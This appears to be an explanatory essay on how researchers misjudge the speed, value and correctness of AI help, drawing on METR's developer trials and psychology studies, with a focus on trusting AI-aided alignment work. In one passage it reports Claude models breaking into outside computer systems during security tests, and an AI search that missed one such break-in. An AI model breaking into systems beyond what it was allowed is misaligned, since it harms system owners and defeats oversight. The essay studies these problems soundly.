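# Why researchers misjudge AI assistance, and what that means for trusting AI-aided alignment work

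## Three things a researcher can misjudge: speed, value and correctness

Many researchers now use AI systems to write code, run experiments, search the literature and draft arguments, and they often misjudge how much time this saves them. In the best-known test, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This raises the question of whether researchers who can't tell if AI saved them time can be trusted to tell if its code or arguments are right.

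The question matters most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because its findings inform decisions about which models are safe to release. AI now plays a substantial part in this work. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's own AI research and development in August 2026, though none of it fully autonomously, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story.

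A researcher who finishes a task with AI can misjudge its speed, value or correctness. An error about speed is a gap between the time they think AI saved and the time it did save. An error about value is a gap between how useful they think the work is and how useful it proves. An error about correctness means accepting a faulty result or rejecting a sound one. A researcher can make one of these errors without the others, because speed, value and correctness can vary independently. For example, a programmer can waste an afternoon getting an AI system to write a script that works perfectly, or spend ten minutes getting an accurate chart that nobody needed.

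### Speed: a subtraction with a missing number

Nobody feels a time saving directly. A person arrives at one by comparing two durations:

felt saving = estimated time without AI − estimated time with AI

In a hypothetical example, a researcher needs a script that counts how often a language model lies in a set of test conversations. She writes it with AI in 72 minutes but remembers it taking an hour. She thinks it would have taken 75 minutes without AI, so she believes AI saved her 15 minutes. If it would actually have taken only 60 minutes without AI, which no one would know in a real case, then AI slowed her down by 12 minutes and her estimate of the saving is off by 27. Of that error, 15 minutes come from overestimating how long the work would have taken without AI, and 12 from misremembering how long it took with AI.

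A timer would have prevented the researcher's memory error, but it could not have measured the counterfactual time, which is how long the same task would have taken without AI. She cannot write the script for the first time again. Experimenters get around this by listing tasks in advance, randomly choosing which ones allow AI, and comparing the average times of the two groups. This gives them an average speedup across comparable tasks, but not the counterfactual time for a single script.

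Even measuring the time a task takes with AI requires deciding whether to include the minutes spent setting up the tool or waiting while it runs. METR, the research organisation behind the 2025 trial, had to make such decisions when it estimated time savings from logs of its own staff's coding sessions. METR (2026), a note on those logs, counted every ten-minute window in which a person had typed at least one message, and counted each window once even if several AI agents were working in it. A second language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the parts that succeeded. Both times were therefore estimates, and according to the note, the engineer's time is probably too long because staff specialise and would do their usual tasks faster than a generic engineer.

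Researchers report the comparison in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the percentage change in time, which Becker and colleagues used:

change in time = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

The other scale is the speed multiple, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it, or 1 ÷ (1 + change in time). In the invented task, the researcher believes she took 60 minutes instead of 75. That is a 20% cut in time and a multiple of 1.25, so she would say AI made her 1.25 times as fast. She actually took 72 minutes instead of 60, a 20% increase in time and a multiple of about 0.83. The two scales differ more when the savings are large. Halving the time gives a multiple of 2, and cutting it by 90% gives a multiple of 10.

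A speedup multiple can be safely converted into a change in time for a single task or for total times, but not when it is an average of several multiples. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour without AI, and with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other takes two hours. The multiples are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 suggests a gain, but the two tasks together take 150 minutes instead of 120, which is 25% longer.

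The timing of the estimate also matters. A forecast speedup is how much faster a person expects AI to make them. Before the work starts, they have to guess both how long it will take with AI and how long it would take without it. A felt speedup is how much faster they believe AI made them, once they have done the work and only the time without AI is still a guess. Someone whose forecast fails can fairly blame a task that turned out harder than it looked. That excuse is weaker for a felt speedup, since by then the person has seen how hard the task was. But they can still come away from months of practice with the same belief they started with, because they never saw how long the work would have taken without AI.

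### Value: faster at what?

Value uplift is how much more useful work a person produces with AI. It differs from speed because people who have AI choose different tasks. METR (2026), in the report of a survey of technical workers, gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the speedup is large, but the project had little need for a dashboard. Alignment researchers face the same temptation. Anthropic reported, in an account of how its staff use Claude, that its alignment and safety teams have it build visual displays of their data. Such a display might be a luxury or might expose a bug in an experiment, and the time saved in building it doesn't show which.

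METR (2026) worked through the difference in a separate note on what happens when people switch tasks. In its example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, but documents take as long as before. The engineer still splits the day evenly, and so produces four documents and eight code changes. How much has AI helped?

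- The old list of tasks took eight hours and would now take six, a gain of 33%.
- The new list takes eight hours and would once have taken twelve, a gain of 50%.
- The gain in value lies between the two, and depends on how well extra code changes make up for documents the engineer did not write. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

The gaps between the three gains widen as AI gets better at one part of the job. In METR's more extreme case, a code change takes one hour instead of five, and the gains become 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value. An engineer who estimated how long the day's output would have taken without AI would report working three times as fast, while producing a little over twice the value. METR's staff use the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that someone takes on only because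 AI has made it quick.

That ordering, with value in the middle, assumes that people divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task, which is an awkward assumption in a report about researchers misjudging that help. METR concedes that people act on the help they perceive, and that the ordering could reverse in practice. An error about speed can therefore lead to an error about value. For example, a researcher who overestimates how much AI helps with plotting will do too much plotting.

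Value is also harder to judge than speed. In its survey, METR defined value by what workers, their teams or their leaders would find valuable, and it asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. To answer, they had to imagine working without AI, as they would when estimating speed, and also judge how much the work was worth.

### Correctness: calibration and discrimination

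People can often check correctness more directly than speed or value. They can run a script's tests or look for gaps in a proof without estimating what would have happened without AI. The need for that estimate makes people's sense of how much AI speeds them up unreliable, but it doesn't necessarily affect someone reviewing AI-written code.

Reviewers overtrust AI output when they accept it more often than its accuracy warrants, and undertrust it when they accept it less often than that. Undertrust wastes good work, but overtrust is usually the more serious error in safety research, so the main number to track is the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as correct.

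Any such rate depends on two abilities that people tend to confuse. Calibration is the match between someone's stated confidence and the actual outcomes. If a calibrated reviewer gives each of many results a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right. Discrimination is the ability to give correct results higher confidence than wrong ones.

A reviewer can be good at calibration but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. An AI system writes ten scripts, of which six are correct and four are faulty. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, state their confidence that each script is correct. Ana says 60% every time. Her calibration is perfect because six in ten are correct, but she has no discrimination because she rates correct and faulty scripts the same. Ben gives 95% to each correct script and 85% to each faulty one. He separates them perfectly, but his calibration is poor because his average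 confidence is 91% and only 60% of the scripts are correct.

If both accept whatever they think more likely right than wrong, both accept all ten scripts, and each has a false-acceptance rate of 100%. The remedies differ. Ben needs only a stricter cut-off: if he sends back everything below 90%, he catches all four faults. No cut-off helps Ana, who needs better tests or a better understanding of the code. (In practice ten items are far too few to measure anyone's calibration, since luck alone could move the result by two or three.)

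Estimating time involves the same two abilities. A programmer may know which of two jobs will take longer and still misjudge how AI will affect the time each one takes.

### What alignment researchers do, and what AI does for them

How well people can check whether work is correct depends on the kind of work. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted alignment research by how people can evaluate it.

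Empirical alignment research resembles ordinary laboratory science. Researchers train models and measure their behavior, such as how often a model deceives its users or whether a change in training makes it less prone to flattery. AI now carries out whole cycles of this work. In a project that Anthropic described in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, one at a time. Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method and the data for it, trained the model, tested the result and tried again. People chose the goal and the rules, and a separate monitoring agent read each method before it ran.

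Some of the output of such a project is easy to check, such as whether a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) has gone up. It is harder to tell whether a higher score means a safer model. Anthropic itself calls its tests only proxies for misbehaviour in the real world. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if they don't. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, and deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. Their worst category is hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic errors of judgement.

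They also point out that seemingly clear-cut work contains hidden judgment calls. When an AI agent red-teams a model (attacks it to find its weaknesses), the agent chooses which bad behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret the model's response and how to present the findings. A reviewer who only confirms that the code runs has not checked any of these choices.

Conceptual alignment research consists of arguments, many of them about systems that do not exist yet. Researchers describe ways a future model might turn against its developers, propose methods for supervising models more capable than people, or try to define precisely what a goal or an agent is. Carlsmith counts research as conceptual when no experiment or formal proof can settle it before people have to rely on it, which leaves them only thinking and argument. He thinks humanity has a poor record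 at this, citing the stubborn disagreements in philosophy and in forecasts of the distant future. By April 2025, he had found models helpful for thinking through conceptual questions, and better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that does not remove his worry, which was about the people who judge the arguments.

A safety assessment combines many pieces of evidence into an overall judgement of how likely a model is to be misaligned. The evidence might include hundreds of behavioural tests, measurements of the model's internal workings and a survey of the staff who use it. Bowkis and colleagues sketch an early stage of automation in which AI agents produce much of this evidence, while people set the direction, decide how far each result applies outside the laboratory and combine the results into the overall judgement. They expect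 agents to do more of the combining later.

Researchers who use AI to gather evidence have to trust that it hasn't missed anything. Anthropic used an AI-driven search to review roughly 141,000 records of security tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. The search missed some other runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth break-in. Staff found these runs only later, while collecting records for METR. Such an omission is harder to notice than a bug because a reviewer can read everything the search returned without finding an error.

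Bowkis and colleagues want the final probability in a safety assessment to be calibrated, but the exercise with ten scripts is little help with this. Ana and Ben could check their judgement by running the scripts and counting the faults. A team assessing a new model gives one probability for one model, and if it was too optimistic, the first clear sign may be harm the model does after release.

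## Timed experiments on AI assistance

Speed is easier to test than the soundness of a safety assessment. Experimenters can time people working with and without AI, ask them how much time they think it saved, and compare their answers with the measured difference. Few studies have done all of this, and METR's early 2025 trial is still the most complete because participating developers estimated the effect of AI both before and after the work.

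### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and tried to split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on that task. Listing the tasks in advance avoided a problem with earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, because it tends to write longer code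 and people may split one job into several.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and logged their own working time, including time spent on corrections after another contributor reviewed the change.

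The developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without it. They forecast beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 2% to 39% longer.

METR also asked 34 outside experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result from a description of the study, and offered most of them up to $50 for an accurate answer. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39% and the machine-learning experts by 38%. Both groups were further off than the developers, so people's overconfidence in their own skill with the tools does not fully explain the error.

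The 19% comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 246 tasks at once:

log(time taken) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 for tasks that allowed it and 0 for the rest, and the change in time is e^b − 1. The formula includes the forecast because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other group. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, so adjusting for the forecast made the headline estimate of the slowdown smaller.

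The evidence that AI slowed the developers down is not strong, because only 16 people took part and the interval starts at a 2% slowdown. An alternative calculation that accounts for chance in which developers took part gives a somewhat wider interval. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger. They estimated a 20% saving, which would be wrong by 20 percentage points even if AI had made no difference, and the interval excludes any saving close to that size.

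The 20% figure is rough. It comes from one exit-survey question, which developers answered with a single number for all their tasks (2 for twice as fast, 0.5 for half as fast). METR held its exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some people were summing up a month or two of work from memory. METR also calculated the average forecast from total times, but the average later belief from individual answers. The drop from 24% to 20% is therefore too small to show anything except that doing the work barely changed the developers' minds.

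Their forecasts of how long each task would take still correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be perfect). They also had some idea of where AI would help. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving rose, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, of a third or more. Like Ben with his ten scripts, they were better at discrimination than at calibration.

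### Why the developers may have been slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using interviews, surveys and 84 hours of usable screen recordings labelled by hand in steps of about ten seconds. They judged five causes likely, ten unclear and six unlikely.

Two likely causes of the slowdown are that the developers knew their code extremely well, which left AI less to add, and that the projects were large and complicated. AI slowed them down most on the kinds of task they had done often before. It could help a lot with unfamiliar tasks. One developer who was new to a particular Git feature thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another likely cause is that the AI lacked knowledge nobody had written down. One developer complained that the model did not account for the need to keep a certain line for compatibility with older versions of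 the software.

The fourth is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI generated, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the result away and wrote the code by hand. On AI tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it.

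Three-quarters of the developers in METR's trial said they read every line of AI code they used, and together the developers rejected more than half of what the AI produced. So although they badly misjudged their speed, they do not seem to have trusted the AI blindly. METR did not score whether each decision to accept or reject code was right, so the trial does not show how often developers accepted code they should have rejected.

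The last of the five explanations is the misjudgement itself. Developers were free to stop using AI whenever they noticed it slowing them down, but they kept using it because they believed it helped. METR warns against relying on any one of these explanations, because the trial was too small to separate them reliably.

### Objections to the trial

The most common objection to the trial is that the developers had not learned the tools. More than half had never used Cursor before. The programmer Simon Willison argued on his blog that AI-assisted coding has a steep learning curve and that the participants were still learning. He pointed to the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who did work faster with AI.

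Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, replied for the team that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools than the trial's developers had. METR had also told the expert forecasters how experienced the developers were, and the forecasters still expected a large gain. Rush accepted that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, which the trial could not test. But he added that developers who had used AI that much might have become worse at working without it, which would raise the measured speedup even if AI helped no more than before.

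The evidence from the one experienced developer weakened after publication, when a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks to the most experienced group changes its result from a speedup of roughly 25% to roughly zero. METR also found similar slowdowns when it left out each developer's first eight AI tasks, so a few days of practice would probably not have removed the slowdown.

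Even if Willison is right, a learning curve explains why the developers were slow but not why they thought they were fast.

A second worry is that developers timed themselves. Where METR had usable recordings, it checked the logged times against the length of the video, and found a slowdown of 25% from the video and 24% from the logs. Cheating was also uncommon, with three cases of AI use in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed. Taking part may also have changed how people worked, and this concern is harder to dismiss. Several developers said the study had sometimes led them to use AI more than was productive. The slowdown was not clearly smaller for those who said they had used AI as normal, but the groups were small.

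Some developers may also have valued AI for making the work easier. One said that AI tasks "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Less effort would be a good reason to use a slower tool. It may also help explain why their answers about speed were wrong, if people mistake ease for speed.

METR (2025) wrote in a note on how it communicates its research that it had worried readers would take the trial as proof that AI tools are not generally useful. The paper lists small new projects and unfamiliar code as places where AI might well save a lot of time. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the slowdown was surprising but quite plausible, and accepted the awkward implication that they should trust their current feeling of being faster less.

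### The late-2025 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, by which time many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained why they no longer trusted the design. The experiment used the same basic method with a larger group of 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour.

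METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR's phrase for the first result, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread, and several secondary reports have presented these results as slowdowns. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having made no difference.

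METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the study missed the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. A growing share of developers refused to take part for $50 an hour because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

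Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, seven would still take two hours each and the other three would take 12 minutes each, so the whole list would take 14.6 hours instead of 20, a saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, METR would time only the other seven and find no saving.

Abandoning tasks partway has a similar effect. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the finished tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

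This argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI would help with. If their expectations were no better than chance, AI would help about as much on the tasks they held back as on the ones they submitted, and leaving tasks out would not bias the result. Both trials give some reason to trust their ranking. In the first, AI slowed developers least on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. For the second, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People can therefore misjudge how much AI helps and still predict which tasks it helps most well enough to bias an experiment through their choice of tasks.

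The fading skills Rush describes would instead increase AI's measured benefit. One developer in the follow-up compared coding by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If such developers have become slower without AI, some of the time AI appears to save them is time they would not have needed a year earlier. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. That is reasonable for developers as they are now, but the effect may partly reflect a loss of unaided skill.

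The follow-up does not show whether developers still overestimate their speed, because METR did not publish an average of their own estimates. METR mentions that some developers reported very high speedups, but cautions that such reports proved unreliable in the first trial. It has since used questionnaires as well. In its survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

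### A case where people guessed too low

People do not always overestimate how much AI helps them. In an experiment reported in 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues asked developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript, some of them with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of such studies, reports that the group with Copilot finished 56% faster, with an interval from 21% to 89%. The participants estimated their productivity gain at about 35%.

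The 56% and 35% figures may not be on the same scale. If 56% faster means 56% less time, as METR's paper treats it, a 35% gain in work done per hour corresponds to only 26% less time. Either way, the participants underestimated how much Copilot had helped.

The job suited AI very well because it was small and self-contained, and the developers could use automatic tests to check whether they had finished. As Becker and colleagues point out, the models' training data also probably included many similar servers. METR's developers, by contrast, were fixing problems in software they knew better than almost anyone.

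People's estimates of how much AI sped them up varied much less than its actual effect. AI cut the time by about half in one experiment and raised it by a fifth in the other, yet both groups said it had made them moderately faster. This would fit if they were mostly reporting a general impression of AI and drawing little on the particular tasks. Two experiments with different people, tools and questions cannot establish this, but they are evidence against correcting everyone's estimate by subtracting a fixed amount.

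Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their clinical notes, 86.5% of whom thought they were spending less time on documentation. Greater use of the tool was associated with slightly less documentation time, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each ten-point rise in use. But the physicians who thought they had saved time were no more likely to have done so than the others.

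### Which part of the estimate is wrong

People who misjudge how much time AI saves may be wrong about how long a task takes with AI or how long it takes without it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both times in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. Their three studies had 2,691 participants in total and used tasks that take under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message.

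In the second study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot. A separate sample of 1,001 people were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with GPT-4o while a hidden timer ran. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds.

| | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds | 5.3 too high |
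| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 42.9 too low |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 48.2 too high |

Nearly nine-tenths of the error came from people's estimates of how long the tasks would take with AI. They knew roughly how long the tasks would take them alone, but their estimates for working with AI were half the actual time. They seem to have left out the work of using it, which included an average of 48.7 seconds writing the prompt and 37.6 seconds dealing with the answer. AI saved 7.5 seconds overall, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and it made people ten seconds slower on the easier half of the tasks.

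The optimism was specific to AI. When Yu and colleagues instead offered some people help from a highly intelligent fellow participant, those people expected to save only about 11 seconds. People also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save them. Unlike with time, they predicted the effort of using AI accurately but expected working alone to be harder than it was.

Practice did not correct the error. In the third study, 592 people started with two tasks using AI, two tasks without it, or no tasks, then did two easy tasks on which they could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by working alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. On these easy tasks, people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer than those who didn't. Yu and colleagues measured these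 effects within one short session and concede that inertia might explain part of them.

The study has three relevant limits. Mostly different people made the predictions and did the tasks (307 were in both samples), so it shows that the population's average prediction was wrong, not that particular people misjudged their own time. The predictions were also forecasts, and nobody in the second study said afterwards how much time they felt AI had saved. Finally, using a chatbot to add two small numbers is very different from having an agent run an experiment overnight.

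METR's first trial points to the same source of error, though, on tasks of about two hours. The paper's averages imply that tasks took about 100 minutes without AI and about 135 with it, before any correction for difficulty. The developers had forecast 106 minutes for the tasks they then did without AI, which was nearly right, but only 87 minutes for the tasks they did with AI, almost 50 too few.

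That explains the forecast, but the developers' belief afterwards is more puzzling, because by then they had logged how long the AI tasks took. Anyone who remembered 135 minutes and still reported a 20% saving must have thought the same tasks would have taken about 169 minutes without AI, although the forecast beforehand was 116. Either the developers had forgotten how long the AI tasks took, or they had decided, having seen the work, that it would have been much harder without help. METR asked only for the overall multiple, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but asking for both durations could.

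### Timing people who run several agents

By late 2025, METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI. One way around this is to give everyone AI and vary the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a METR pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

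Because METR sets the task, participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best, and nobody has to give AI up. The task is also closer to an alignment researcher's daily work than fixing a bug in a web library is. But 1.8 is one model's advantage over another on a single task, so it doesn't show how long the work would have taken without AI. The result also comes without participants' estimates of their own speed, so it can't show whether researchers have become better at judging AI assistance since 2025.

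The table sets out what people forecast, what they felt and what the timers recorded. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Experiment | Forecast | Felt | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 24% less time (outside experts: 38–39% less) | 20% less time | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | – | – | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
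| METR, late 2025, new developers | – | – | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Copilot experiment, reviewed by Lobentanzer | – | about 35% more productive | 56% faster (21% to 89%) |
| Yu and colleagues, short tasks | 55.7 seconds saved | – | 7.5 seconds saved |
| METR, fixed research task | – | – | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model |

Only two of these experiments include both participants' estimates of their speedup and a measured speedup. Participants overestimated the speedup in one and underestimated it in the other. Both experiments used tools that are now far out of date. They show that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saved them, but they are a poor basis for predicting how wrong someone would be with the models of December 2026.

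Measuring how long a task takes has also become harder. Some developers in the follow-up told METR that they could not say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. For example, a task might take 45 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer might spend ten minutes writing instructions, do other work for 40 minutes, and then spend ten minutes checking the result. Counting from start to finish, the task took 60 minutes, 33% longer than by hand. Counting only the developer's attention, it took 20 minutes, 56% less time than by hand. Both figures are correct, and someone who says that AI "saved time" could be using either measure.

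Whether to measure attention or elapsed time depends on the purpose. Attention is the right measure of how much of a busy researcher's time a task takes up, provided that the researcher spent the 40 minutes on something useful and that switching back and forth didn't harm either job. Elapsed time matters more when a safety test has to finish before a model's release. A timed experiment can handle this if the measure is chosen in advance and covers everything a person did in a day or a week. METR has considered assigning people to use AI for all their tasks or for none, which would suit that approach. But such experiments need many more participants to detect the same effect, and the people who rely on AI most would be even less willing to join.

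Nor does a speedup in coding convert directly into a speedup in research. METR (2026), in a July note on AI's effect on Anthropic's researchers, used a standard formula from economics for the conversion:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is how many times more research a person produces, β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI, and g is the speedup in coding. σ is how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and writing. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40% of their time coding and now codes three times as fast. Their research output rises by a factor of only 1.36 if extra code is no substitute for the other work (σ = 0), and by 1.8 if it is a fairly good substitute (σ = 2). METR does not know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it calculated results for a range of values.

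## Laboratory studies of ease, effort and time

The developers in METR's first trial logged their own hours and still believed that AI had saved them time. Psychologists were studying this kind of error long before language models existed, and their experiments suggest several possible causes. Some distort only people's sense of time. Others affect whether people think that a statement is true, that a piece of work is good or that they understand a mechanism, and these could also lead a researcher to accept a faulty result.

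### Forecasts that leave out the trouble

People often underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks took longer. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in 1979. In the classic demonstration, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted only 49 days. When other participants thought aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about their plans for the task and seldom about how earlier tasks had gone.

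The basic finding has held up well. *Backward planning*, a later paper on how people predict completion times, lists studies that found the same optimism in many personal, academic and work tasks.

The planning fallacy alone does not make people overrate AI. Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, and someone forecasts 75 and 60. Both forecasts are a quarter too low, but the forecast saving of 20% is exactly right. People overestimate the saving only if they are more optimistic about work done with AI than about unaided work. This happened in METR's trial and in the short tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, where people's forecasts were close for unaided work and far too low for work with AI. When people plan to use AI, they may picture little more than writing a prompt and reading the answer, and leave out the failed attempts. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest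 that people lack a vivid picture of working with such a new technology.

Neither experiment tested that explanation. A future study could do so by having some people recall their last few AI tasks before forecasting the next one. Buehler and colleagues tried this with ordinary work, and the optimism went away when people had to connect their past experience to the present task.

### Misremembering how long things took

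In 2005, Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult the past, but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that people's estimates of past and future durations were biased in similar ways, and that experience with a task affected both alike. People did not underestimate how long a task would take when it was new to them, as one would expect if the error comes from memory.

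Correcting people's memory of how long a task took also helps them predict the next one. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told students how long they had taken to count paper or write an essay, then asked them to predict how long a similar task would take. In a third experiment, people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades learned how long a task took others on average. Predictions improved in all three experiments.

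Faulty memory could explain why people feel that AI sped them up after they finish a task, which the planning fallacy can't, because they have nothing left to plan. But it fits the evidence on AI badly. Yu and colleagues suspect that people underestimate how long AI tasks take because AI is new, whereas Roy and Christenfeld found that people didn't underestimate new tasks. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) also found that, for tasks of one to 15 minutes, people overestimated the time taken by those under two minutes and underestimated it for longer ones. The tasks in Yu and colleagues' study took about a minute and a half with or without AI, so people should have slightly overestimated both, but they overestimated only the unaided work.

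Forgetting the same share of time on every long task would not create a false saving in METR's trial either. The developers would have had to forget a larger share of their time on the AI tasks than on the unaided ones. If they still trusted their forecasts for unaided work, they would have had to forget nearly a third of the time they spent on the AI tasks to estimate a 20% saving.

### Mental load can make time seem longer or shorter

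Perhaps AI tasks seem shorter because they are easier. Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *How cognitive load affects duration judgments*, combined 117 experiments on how mental load affects people's sense of time. By load they mean the demands a task makes on attention and working memory. In a typical comparison, some people solve hard anagrams and others easy ones, and then everyone estimates how long they spent. The measure is a ratio:

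duration judgement ratio = judged duration ÷ actual duration

The effect of load on this ratio depends on whether people know in advance that they will be judging the time. If they know, harder work makes the time seem shorter, probably because it leaves less attention for tracking time. If the question comes as a surprise, harder work makes the time seem longer. People then have to reconstruct the duration from memory, and a stretch in which more happened seems to have lasted longer. Across all the experiments, a heavier load lowered the ratio by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect, but this average combines the two opposite patterns.

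If AI makes work easier, people who track time as they work should overestimate how long they spend with AI, relative to harder unaided work. People who are unexpectedly asked afterward should underestimate it. METR's developers were in both situations, because they logged their time as they worked and later gave one overall estimate of AI's effect. Only the underestimation expected in the second situation would produce the error they made.

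The prediction changes again for someone running several agents. Block and colleagues count switching between kinds of mental work as a form of load, so a day of switching between agents should seem long in retrospect. People would then underestimate how much time AI saved them.

This argument extrapolates a long way from the laboratory evidence. Block and colleagues included judgements of durations as short as three seconds, and classed a minute or more as long. No published experiment seems to vary both the use of AI and whether people know they will have to judge the time. Until someone runs one, mental load is a possible but weak explanation for why people feel that AI speeds them up.

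### Ease of reading and the feeling of truth

Processing fluency, or how easy something feels to take in, could affect how people judge both time and proofs. The explanations so far give no reason to expect that someone who misjudges time will also misjudge a proof.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against a white background. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easier ones true significantly more often than chance.

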